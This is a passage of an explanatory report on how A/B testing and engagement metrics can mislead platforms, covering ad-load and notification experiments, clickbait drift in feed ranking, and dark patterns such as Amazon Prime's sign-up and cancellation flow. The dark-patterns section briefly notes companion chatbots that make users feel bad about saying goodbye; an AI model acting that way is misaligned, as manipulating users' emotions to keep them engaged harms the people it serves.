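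Pandora's results don't support a general rule that fewer ads earn more money. Listeners in the group with the most ads heard about 38 percent more ads per hour than the control group and listened about 3 percent less, so they still heard roughly a third more ads in total. The contrast with Google may come partly from how the two companies sell ads. An audio ad plays whether or not anyone pays attention, while a search ad that people have learned to ignore earns nothing. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) argues that users are in general less sensitive to ads than to paying money, which would help explain why most platforms rely on advertising.

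More advertising doesn't always drive people away. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment by Sahni and Zhang in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads were informative. Google's model would predict this result for good ads.

### When the effect changes direction

At Pandora the early result was too small but had the right sign. In a Facebook test of notifications, even the sign changed over time. One group received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance, such as those a model predicted the user would rate five out of five in a survey. The company's analysts report in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) that visits fell at first. They kept the experiment going because they thought more satisfied users would eventually use the product more. Visits slowly recovered, and after a year this group was using Facebook more than the control group.

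The analysts attribute this to people opening the app more often on their own when they are interrupted less. But the test changed both the number of notifications and their relevance, so it can't show how much each contributed. Results from Instagram suggest that the choice of notifications matters. Instagram switched from sending the notifications people were likely to click to sending those most likely to change what they did (Meta, 2022). It sent far fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

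For more than a year, Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that show something is waiting for the user. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7 percent. The gain later shrank to 2.5 percent.

Two more reversals involve the quality of content. Facebook's ranking formula includes quality scores, which rate a post or its source the same way for every viewer. The company removed some of these scores for a random group of users. The most important of those removed had reduced the reach of clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month the group was more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more items. After two years it was less active than other users. Removing the scores would probably have looked beneficial in a two-week test.

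YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent. By three months it had recovered, and it then rose above that of a holdback group. If YouTube had decided at three weeks based on watch time alone, it would have reversed the change.

The evidence for Facebook and YouTube is thinner than for Pandora. The one-month figure for Facebook comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a book published four years later, so readers can't check the size of the eventual loss or its margin of error. The YouTube figures come from another book, which quotes Cristos Goodrow, who worked on YouTube's recommendations. As far as these accounts show, neither company used Google's method of giving both groups the same version afterwards. Users may have learned what to expect from the feed, but other things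 also change over two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that in many long experiments the treatment keeps changing, as engineers update it or the ranking system learns from new data. Facebook's holdback group may therefore have been missing something slightly different after two years than after one month.

Still, in both cases the lower-quality feed looked better for the first few weeks and worse later, even though one company removed quality terms and the other strengthened them.

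### Novelty, and trends that are only noise

Some early effects fade within days as the novelty wears off. On the msn.com home page, Microsoft replaced a button for its Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose 28 percent, and clicks on the whole page rose 4.7 percent. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that the extra clicks on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. The paper suggests that people who expected Outlook.com kept clicking because the button seemed broken. Clicks on the button next to it also rose 27 percent, perhaps because people were checking whether anything else had stopped working. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users further.

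A novelty effect is a burst of activity that dies down as people get used to a change. In the opposite case, a primacy effect, people do worse with a new design until they learn to use it. Sadeghi and colleagues count both as user learning, but they need different treatment from the slow changes at Google and Pandora. Kohavi and colleagues say the difference between the groups usually settles after about a week, so a team can wait, leave out the first week or look only at new users, who have no habits to unlearn. These methods don't help with an effect that takes a year to build.

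Google's two comparisons could help distinguish novelty from a deeper change in attitude. People seeing the Mail button for the first time would click it more than people who had seen it for weeks, so comparing new and long-exposed users would show a difference. If Microsoft then gave everyone the old button back, that difference should mostly vanish. But people who have learned to distrust a site's ads would still ignore them after the ads improved, at least for a while.

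Many apparent trends are due to chance rather than to novelty or learning. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from an A/A test, which compares two identical versions, so the true effect is zero. The estimated effect starts out negative and rises steadily over four days, and a hopeful developer would expect it to turn positive on the fifth. With only one day of data, the estimate can be far from zero by chance, and it drifts back as more users arrive. In a three-week test of a change with no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95 percent of final estimates. The line also looks smoother than a plot of separate daily results would, because each day's cumulative figure includes all the days before it.

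Plotting results by each person's number of days in the test, instead of by date, creates another problem. Only people who visit often reach their fifth day within a short test. If these people respond differently from others, the effect will seem to change over time even if no one's response has changed. Sadeghi and colleagues instead measure how the gap between the same two groups changes from an earlier period to a later one. Their method is easier to use than Google's design and can detect smaller amounts of learning, but a seasonal change in the effect can look like learning.

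### How often do results reverse?

Reversals appear to be rare. Kohavi and colleagues looked for cases at Microsoft in which novelty or primacy had turned a significant result into a significant result in the opposite direction, and found none. Sigerson and colleagues report that Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that a decision made at two weeks would have matched one made at two months in 95 percent of them. Most of the experts at their workshop didn't consider reversals a common problem, and thought they were overrepresented in published work because they make better stories.

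They did name some exceptions, including changes to the quality or relevance of content, which fits the Bing, Facebook and YouTube cases. Another is aggressive selling in games, where revenue rises until players leave. Some pricing tests can also mislead. The overall rate is therefore of limited use to a team that is changing how much clickbait people see. Even at 5 percent, a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year would make 500 wrong decisions, although many would involve small effects or borderline results.

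The counts have their own biases. Two months is short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adapt. Microsoft's search counted only cases where both the early and late results were statistically significant, which is hard to achieve for a metric like sessions per user that hardly moves. Sigerson and colleagues say there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, because long experiments are expensive and companies mostly reserve them for their most important changes.

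Companies also tend to end losing tests early. Kohavi and colleagues recommend this because, in their experience, a significant loss after two weeks usually gets worse. Stopping early saves time, but a company that does so will seldom see a loss turn into a gain. Facebook's analysts let one losing test run for a year, which is the only reason the company found that sending fewer notifications could increase use.

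## What does optimizing for clicks and reactions do to content?

The experiments so far mostly changed something a company controls, such as its ads, notifications or ranking. But most of what people see on a social network comes from outsiders. Clickbait drift is a gradual shift of content towards whatever gets the reactions a site counts, whether or not people value it afterwards. The site first selects the existing items that get the most reactions. Then writers, video makers and political parties see what does well and produce more of it.

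### Which headlines win

Upworthy, an American news site founded in 2012, presented itself as a source of positive news and attracted 80 million visitors in November 2013. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising ones on randomly chosen visitors. Researchers later published the records of 32,487 of these tests.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 tests, each comparing different headlines for the same story. Visitors saw the 53,699 headlines more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while each positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39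 percent to about 1.42 percent.

An editor could not have seen the effect of a negative word in a single test. Each headline got about 3,800 views on average, and with that few views, chance typically moves the difference between two click rates by about 0.27 percentage points, more than eight times that effect. If two headlines differed only by one negative word, the more negative one would get the higher click rate in about 55 percent of tests. A site that always published the winner would still end up with more negative headlines than its editors had proposed, even if nobody chose to be negative. Upworthy's editors used slightly more positive words than negative ones.

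Robertson and colleagues found that sad words increased clicks, while joyful words and words associated with fear reduced them. Words associated with anger had no clear effect. The researchers had expected both anger and fear words to attract clicks. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks. Longer headlines and those using "I", "she", "they" or the indefinite article "a" also did better, while "we" reduced clicks. Winning headlines therefore tended to be fairly long, somewhat sad and about an unnamed person.

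Researchers later found that the headlines in some of the archive's tests had received suspiciously unequal numbers of views. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, explains that a caching service had probably stored one version of the page and shown it to everyone for a while before moving on to the next. Visitors at different times of day would then have seen different headlines, so the headlines wouldn't have been assigned at random. The problem may have affected the 22 percent of tests run from June 2013 to January 2014. Both teams repeated their analyses without these tests and got almost the same results.

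The experiments don't show how people felt about the articles they opened, and Upworthy's readers may not be typical. Its headlines also seem to have become less effective over time. In Robertson and colleagues' analysis, a headline published one standard deviation later in the site's history had about 27 percent lower odds of a click, a far larger effect than that of any type of word. The researchers suggest that readers had tired of the style, which would be the kind of user learning Google found with ads. But Upworthy didn't randomize publication dates, so a change in its audience could also explain the decline.

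### Are popular items worse?

Many platform employees at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had found that items with more engagement tended to have lower quality scores. They thought the problem was worst for political and health content and for posts that spread through long chains of resharing. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring. Another found that users more often rated posts "bad for the world" when those posts were in the top 1 or 2 percent by reach. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even if they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

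The correlation between engagement and quality is hard to measure because a platform mostly has data on the posts it chose to show. Suppose half of all posts are engaging, half are good, and the two traits are independent. If the feed leaves out posts that are neither, all the unengaging posts that remain are good, but only half of the engaging ones are. Engagement then appears to go with low quality, although the two are unrelated in the full set of posts. Cunningham and colleagues point out this kind of bias, but report that participants thought the evidence was often strong enough despite it.

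YouTube disagrees about its own site. In a 2021 explanation of its recommendations, it wrote that it had seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average. People upload far more videos claiming that the Earth is flat than that it is round, but the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average. This comparison is weak because YouTube had been recommending borderline videos less since 2019, and recommendations bring in many of the views. The average is also of limited use because a ranking system picks a handful of items from thousands, so a type of content can be unpopular on average and still be overrepresented at the top.

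### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos by how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Someone looking for a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding the match. Each disappointing click counted as a success, much as repeated searches did during the Bing bug.

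Video makers had learned to exploit this. In a 2012 post about the change, YouTube mentioned thumbnails showing cleavage, and WNYC Studios covered the "Reply Girls", who gamed the recommendations with irrelevant videos. Both steps of the drift occurred here, since YouTube promoted misleading videos and people made them so that YouTube would promote them.

In March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that increased watch time, the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time on the videos that followed. Views immediately fell by 20 percent. According to Business Insider, as many people visited as before, and watch time rose. An A/B test decided by views would have led YouTube to reject the change.

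Video makers soon adapted to the new measure. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither change would necessarily work, because it was measuring the whole viewing session. But they had already changed their videos to suit what they thought the measure was, so rumours about a ranking formula can affect content, just as the formula itself can.

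Optimizing for watch time makes it harder to profit from a misleading title, because people who feel cheated leave. But it doesn't separate videos people value from those they find hard to stop watching. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, watch time corresponds to session length, which can rise while the user's benefit falls. In a 2012 post, YouTube treated more watching as a sign that viewers were happier. By 2021 the company was writing that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos, and it had added surveys to find out which videos people valued.

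### Facebook's formula for meaningful interactions

In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook than before, and the company designed a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", in little over a month. It launched the measure in early 2018, moving away from time spent as a measure. Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, said the company had been slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing contact between people.

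Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes the formula from internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment of about five different words could count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

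Consider two invented posts, ignoring closeness. For every 1,000 people who see it, a holiday photograph gets 60 likes and 2 significant comments. A post attacking a politician gets 15 likes, 10 angry emoji and 5 significant comments. The photograph has four times as many likes, but the formula gives

$$\text{photograph: } 60+2\times 30=120,\qquad \text{attack: } 15+10\times 5+5\times 30=215.$$

Most of the attack's points come from comments. If the angry emoji earned no points, the attack would still have 165, more than the photograph. An argument in the comments therefore counts heavily even if nobody uses the emoji.

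To set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual to estimate how much more people would post in response. So Facebook wanted to influence what users produced from the start, but it measured this by the number of posts they wrote. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

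The formula worked well at first by the company's usual measures. An internal review found that the formula had increased interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed during 2018. But in April 2018, Facebook found that it was losing daily users on Android phones in India, and by September it was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that the formula was no longer increasing the number of sessions.

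An internal memo from November 2018 reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers. Its writer warned that some publishers would respond by choosing profit over their readers' wellbeing. In April 2019, another internal note collected complaints from European political parties that engagement with positive posts and policy posts had collapsed. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning.

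This is the most direct evidence that producers adapted to Facebook's formula, but it consists of what the parties said about themselves. Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and Facebook didn't keep the old formula for any group of parties that could serve as a comparison. Their account is plausible mainly because it fits the incentives and came from parties that disliked the result. It is also consistent with a 2019 report, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Some producers did not need political content. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that many of the most popular Facebook pages for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans had foreign administrators, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, who copied posts that had already done well elsewhere.

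### The angry emoji

In 2017, Facebook began giving reaction emoji five times the weight of a like because it believed they showed a stronger emotional response. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 the company's data scientists found angry reactions to be much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

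Emoji reactions were also ambiguous. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, and in Myanmar, people took "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Facebook's ranking system counted both reactions in the post's favour, so users who clicked "angry" would then see more of what they disliked.

Employees proposed lowering the weight of "angry" several times in 2019, but Facebook hesitated to treat some emotions as worth less than others. One employee noted that anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. The weights changed in stages, measured here in likes:

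| Reaction | 2017 | 2018 | Earlier in 2020 | From September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Love, sad | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large these effects were. Facebook was also adjusting other signals at the time, including single-character comments, which had each counted as much as 15 likes.

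Reason (2021) objects that "love" had the same extra weight as "angry" and was about 25 times as common, with 11 billion clicks a week compared with 429 million. That is fair for the feed as a whole, where angry reactions, at five points each, would have supplied less than 2 percent of all the points from likes, "love" and "angry" together. But the feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of posts, so they could still decide whether a false story about vaccines reached the top of someone's feed.

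High weights also made it harder for Facebook to limit harmful posts. Its software could halve the score of a post it classified as bad. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts could still rank at the top after their scores were halved. Live video had a weight of up to 600, which Facebook capped at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

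Facebook still used comments and reshares to rank posts after cutting the angry emoji. In 2021, it stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop reported that they also rank political and health content differently from other content.

### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

None of this shows how much hostile content comes from the ranking and how much from users' choices. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts however the feed is ranked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

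In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in a survey that mixed the two timelines in random order. Effects are in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological timeline:

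| Measure | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the writer's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because Twitter tests how its ranking affects whether users return. Readers instead felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site overall, but for political tweets it favoured content that people said they wanted less.

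The emphasis on anger differs from the Upworthy results, where angry words had no clear effect. A possible reason, suggested by Robertson and colleagues, is that clicking on an article is private, while sharing one is public and shows others which side a person is on. Twitter's ranking used predictions of public actions such as replies and retweets. Optimizing for clicks may therefore favour sadness, while optimizing for public reactions may favour anger. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies also differ in their content and measures.

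Milli and colleagues then built an alternative timeline from stated preferences, using the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty in the survey. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The timeline also had fewer tweets from political opponents. So ranking by what people say they want can make a feed calmer but also show them more views they already hold.

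When a user had rated several tweets equally, the researchers chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own political side. Both versions had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so neither shows what a platform could do with its full supply of tweets. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each timeline only once.

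### What happens when the ranking is switched off

Engagement ranking gets people to use a product more. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Time spent fell by about 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. On Twitter, a group that had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day.

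The chronological feeds weren't clearly better, either. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), which describes the Meta experiment, reports that these feeds showed more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. The share of untrustworthy content rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook's chronological feed also showed less uncivil content, which fits the Twitter audit, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

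Facebook's normal ranking combined engagement predictions with quality terms that pushed unreliable sources down. The chronological feed removed the engagement predictions and much of this protection, so the rise in untrustworthy content doesn't show that engagement ranking favours reliable sources. Because the experiment compared two whole systems, it is a good argument against simply switching to chronological order, but a poor measure of what the engagement predictions do by themselves.

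These experiments also leave out the second step of the drift, in which producers adapt to the ranking. Only a small share of users got the chronological feed, so publishers and politicians kept writing for the ranked one, and participants saw the same supply of posts in a different order. If a platform dropped engagement ranking for everyone, producers might gradually change what they make, but no experiment that randomizes only readers can measure that.

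Users also adapt to a ranking system, so turning it off may not reveal its effect. The Meta experiment found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested turning the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks.

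Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the algorithm off for existing users had no comparable effect on their views, although this group was about three times as large. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties.

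Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative political activists. People kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. The Twitter audit's comparison could therefore understate the ranking's total effect, because its chronological timeline showed posts from accounts that users may have found through the ranking.

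Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent study on X that left the ranked feed in place and used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. This influenced affective polarization, which neither the Meta experiment nor Gauthier and colleagues' own had significantly changed. Moving only these posts tests their effect on viewers more directly than switching the whole feed does. A switch alters many things at once, and their effects can cancel out.

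## When do tests on sales and sign-ups favour manipulative design?

Many companies pick the winners of A/B tests by conversion, because a purchase costs users money and so seems a better sign of what they want than a click. But a company can also raise conversion with interface designs that make it easy to buy or sign up by accident, or hard to refuse or undo the choice. Such designs are called dark patterns, which steer users into choices they would not make if well informed and unpressured.

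| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes one choice take much more effort than another | Joining takes one click and cancelling takes six |
| Hidden information | Puts a cost or condition where people tend to miss it | Small grey text says that a free trial becomes a paid plan |
| False urgency | Invents a deadline or shortage so that people decide quickly | A countdown restarts whenever the page reloads |
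| Nagging | Repeats a request until agreeing is less trouble than refusing | A pop-up returns on every visit |
| Preselected options | Counts on people to leave a setting as they found it | A box that is already ticked adds insurance |

Other designs use guilt or a confusingly worded question, and some companion chatbots try to make users feel bad about saying goodbye.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) reserve the term "dark patterns" for interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate people. Testing can produce the same interfaces without anyone intending it. A team might try ten button labels and keep the one that gets the most sign-ups. If that label won because people misread it, the site now misleads its customers.

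### Persuaded or trapped?

A hypothetical shop sells a delivery club membership for $15 a month. Of every 1,000 shoppers who see a clear offer, 50 join, and all of them mean to. With a confusing offer, 50 still join on purpose and another 30 join by mistake. The A/B test shows 60 percent more sign-ups, the same result it would show if a better offer had persuaded 30 more people to join.

The confusing offer may still win even if the test runs until the mistaken members have cancelled. Suppose that willing members stay for 12 months on average, while mistaken members take three months to notice the charge. The clear offer brings in $50\times 12\times 15=\$9{,}000$. The confusing offer brings in the same amount plus $30\times 3\times 15=\$1{,}350$ from mistaken members, so it earns 15 percent more even after they have all left.

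Automatic renewals are also a poor measure of satisfaction. People decide whether to visit a search engine again, but a subscription can renew every month because the customer has forgotten about it.

The shop could instead check how many new members use the service, ask for refunds or say in a survey that they never meant to join. Use is an imperfect measure, because someone who joined by mistake may get free delivery on the next order without realizing why.

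### An experiment with mild and aggressive versions

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on a sample of American adults chosen to resemble the population. After a survey about privacy, the researchers offered participants identity theft protection from a partner company, free for six months and then either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants didn't know the offer was fictitious.

The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who picked the second then had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and give a reason. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown before people could move on. A trick question at the end asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline, with the answers "No, cancel" and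 "Yes".

| Version | Participants | Signed up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 644 | 73 | 11.3% |
| Mild | 600 | 155 | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 518 | 217 | 41.9% |

The aggressive version nearly quadrupled sign-ups, but people who saw it were angrier and more of them abandoned the survey. The table leaves out 65 people who quit during the aggressive version. If all of them count as refusals, its sign-up rate falls to about 37 percent, still far above the others.

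The mild version more than doubled sign-ups without a backlash comparable to the aggressive version's. A company's guardrail metric for complaints or for people leaving the page might therefore stop the aggressive version, but it would probably not stop the mild one. The mild version also worked significantly better on people with less education, a difference that would not show in an average over all users.

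Price made no difference to sign-ups among people who saw the dark patterns, even when a second, larger experiment raised it from $8.99 to $38.99 a month. If people had weighed the offer and liked it, a fee more than four times as high should have put some of them off. A company could run a rough check on its own sign-up page by testing a much higher price. If sign-ups don't fall, many people probably aren't taking in the price.

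The second experiment also tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Guilt-laden wording and claims that many others had signed up worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act at once had no measurable effect. A company that tested all of these on sign-ups would drop the urgent messages and keep the designs most likely to cause misunderstanding.

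Nobody in either experiment paid or entered a card number, so the rates may be higher than a real shop would get. The comparison between versions is more reliable because every group saw the same fictitious offer.

### How common are dark patterns?

In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues used software to visit 11,286 English-language shopping sites and collect text from their product and checkout pages. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites (11.1 percent). The most common were low-stock messages (632 cases) and countdown timers (393). Not all of these were false, since a shop may really be running out of a product.

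These are mostly the urgent messages that had no effect in the experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz. They may work better for shoes than for identity protection, or shops may use them without careful testing. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, so some shops may have installed what a vendor sold them.

The survey also undercounts the techniques that worked best. The software read text and didn't buy anything, so it couldn't observe what happens when a customer tries to cancel, and it recorded only 31 hard-to-cancel subscriptions. More popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns. They probably also run more A/B tests, but a survey of finished pages can't show whether the patterns came from testing.

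### Amazon Prime

Records of the tests rarely become public. Some did when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and video streaming. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) draws on Amazon's internal documents, but it presents only the agency's side, and Amazon disputed it.

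According to the complaint, Amazon interrupted shoppers on their way to checkout with a page about Prime. A large orange button said "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and clicking it started a trial that turned into a paid membership, recently priced at $14.99 a month. To refuse, shoppers had to find a less conspicuous link saying they did not want fast, free shipping. The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print.

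Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. The "End Membership" button only opened the next stage. Amazon called this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war, and used it in the United States from 2016 to April 2023.

The FTC alleges that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. That measure doesn't distinguish members who reconsidered from those who gave up. An internal working group reported that some people left the process early because they thought they had already cancelled. To separate these cases, the FTC points to members who started to cancel, didn't finish, and then used no Prime services for the next 30 days. The number of such members is blacked out in the public version of the complaint.

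Amazon's designers and researchers also tried to make joining clearer, and the complaint describes what happened each time:

- In 2018, a team tested a button that said "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" link and a more visible price on a small share of customers. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division ended the project.
- In 2019, a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, told the division to improve the process, but only "while not hurting signups".
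- In September 2020, Amazon introduced a "No thanks" button, a visible price and a clearer label for everyone in the United States. Subscriptions fell, Prime was going to miss its financial goals, and in December executives decided to undo the changes.
- In 2021, an internal memo cited the experiments as a reason not to make sign-up clearer all at once, because of the "shock to business performance". Amazon made some changes that year, which the FTC attributes to pressure from regulators.

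If some people are joining by mistake, a successful correction has to reduce sign-ups. Grandinetti's alleged instruction made sign-ups a guardrail metric, which ruled out any such correction.

The choice of control also made clearer pages look worse. According to one of the 2020 memos, the experiments compared each clearer page with the confusing page already in use. The baseline included any mistaken sign-ups, so removing them looked like a loss. The memo called the accumulated problem a "clarity debt" and proposed considering members' trust as well.

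Amazon did have a measure that favoured clarity. It judged a separate design organization partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed, and accidental sign-ups counted as one. But that organization had no authority over the Prime checkout pages, and the division that did was judged largely on subscriber numbers. The two groups already agreed that clearer pages would reduce sign-ups and disagreed about whether to accept the loss, so more data about confused customers would not have settled the dispute.

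The public complaint also redacts the size of the falls in sign-ups. A fall alone doesn't show how many of the lost members would have joined by mistake, because "free two-day shipping" may attract willing customers better than "free trial". Amazon's surveys of people who cancelled are more direct evidence, because some said they had never meant to join.

### What the court decided

On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left the jury to decide whether cancelling was "simple" in the legal sense, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains.

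At the trial, Amazon's lawyer said that the FTC had "cherry-picked" internal documents and that unintended sign-ups mainly affected a small portion of customers. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*, the lawyer also cited data showing that cancelling took about 40 seconds before the 2023 change. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of people who tried to cancel and failed.

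The two sides settled on 25 September, before the jury could decide. The FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms during sign-up, and let people cancel easily by the same method they used to join. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither Amazon nor the executives admitted guilt. A court had established that Amazon was at fault in how it disclosed its terms, but it never ruled on the FTC's account of why the company rejected the clearer pages.

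### Do customers punish these designs?

A common reply is that tricking customers is bad business because they cancel, complain and shop elsewhere. On this view, a company that looks far enough ahead will avoid dark patterns without being forced to. Amazon's removal of its pop-up ads seems to support this.

The argument depends on a few quantities. Let $F$ be the fees a mistaken member pays before noticing, $L$ the profit the company would otherwise make from that person's later purchases, and $d$ the probability that the person finds out and leaves for good. Ignoring refunds and fines, the trick pays if

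$$F>d\times L.$$

In the invented shop, $F$ is $45. With $L$ at $200, the trick loses money only if more than 22.5 percent of mistaken members leave for good.

Customers are most likely to punish a design when they notice it, know whom to blame, buy often and can easily go elsewhere. Pop-up ads at a shop meet the first three conditions. Forgotten subscriptions go unnoticed for months, and meanwhile $F$ keeps growing. People who do notice may blame themselves for not reading the page. Customers are also less likely to punish mild patterns, because these provoke so little anger. If competitors use the same tricks, leaving doesn't help much. The FTC says that Amazon's executives asked how competitors handled enrolment and cancellation before deciding what to do about their own.

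People also can't reliably protect themselves by being careful. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up study by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, who built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video site. Obstruction, preselected options and confusing wording still worked on people the researchers had told to protect their privacy as much as possible. Nagging was also effective.

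A company would struggle to measure the damage to its reputation even if it wanted to. Suppose that 3 percent of shoppers join by mistake, and a fifth of those then halve their spending. Average spending across all shoppers falls by only 0.3 percent. By the approximation used earlier for Bing, and again assuming the standard deviation equals the mean, a test would need about 1.8 million people in each group to detect this reliably, while a few thousand would be enough to detect the rise in sign-ups.

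The complaint says that Neil Lindsay, the executive then responsible for Prime, told designers that people who joined unknowingly would discover how good it was and stay. Some probably did. But members who never use Prime don't benefit, and a company could get the same result by offering a free trial that ends unless the customer chooses to continue.

### The law on designs chosen by testing

Neither American nor European law forbids testing a sign-up page on conversion. Both restrict the designs that such a test may select.

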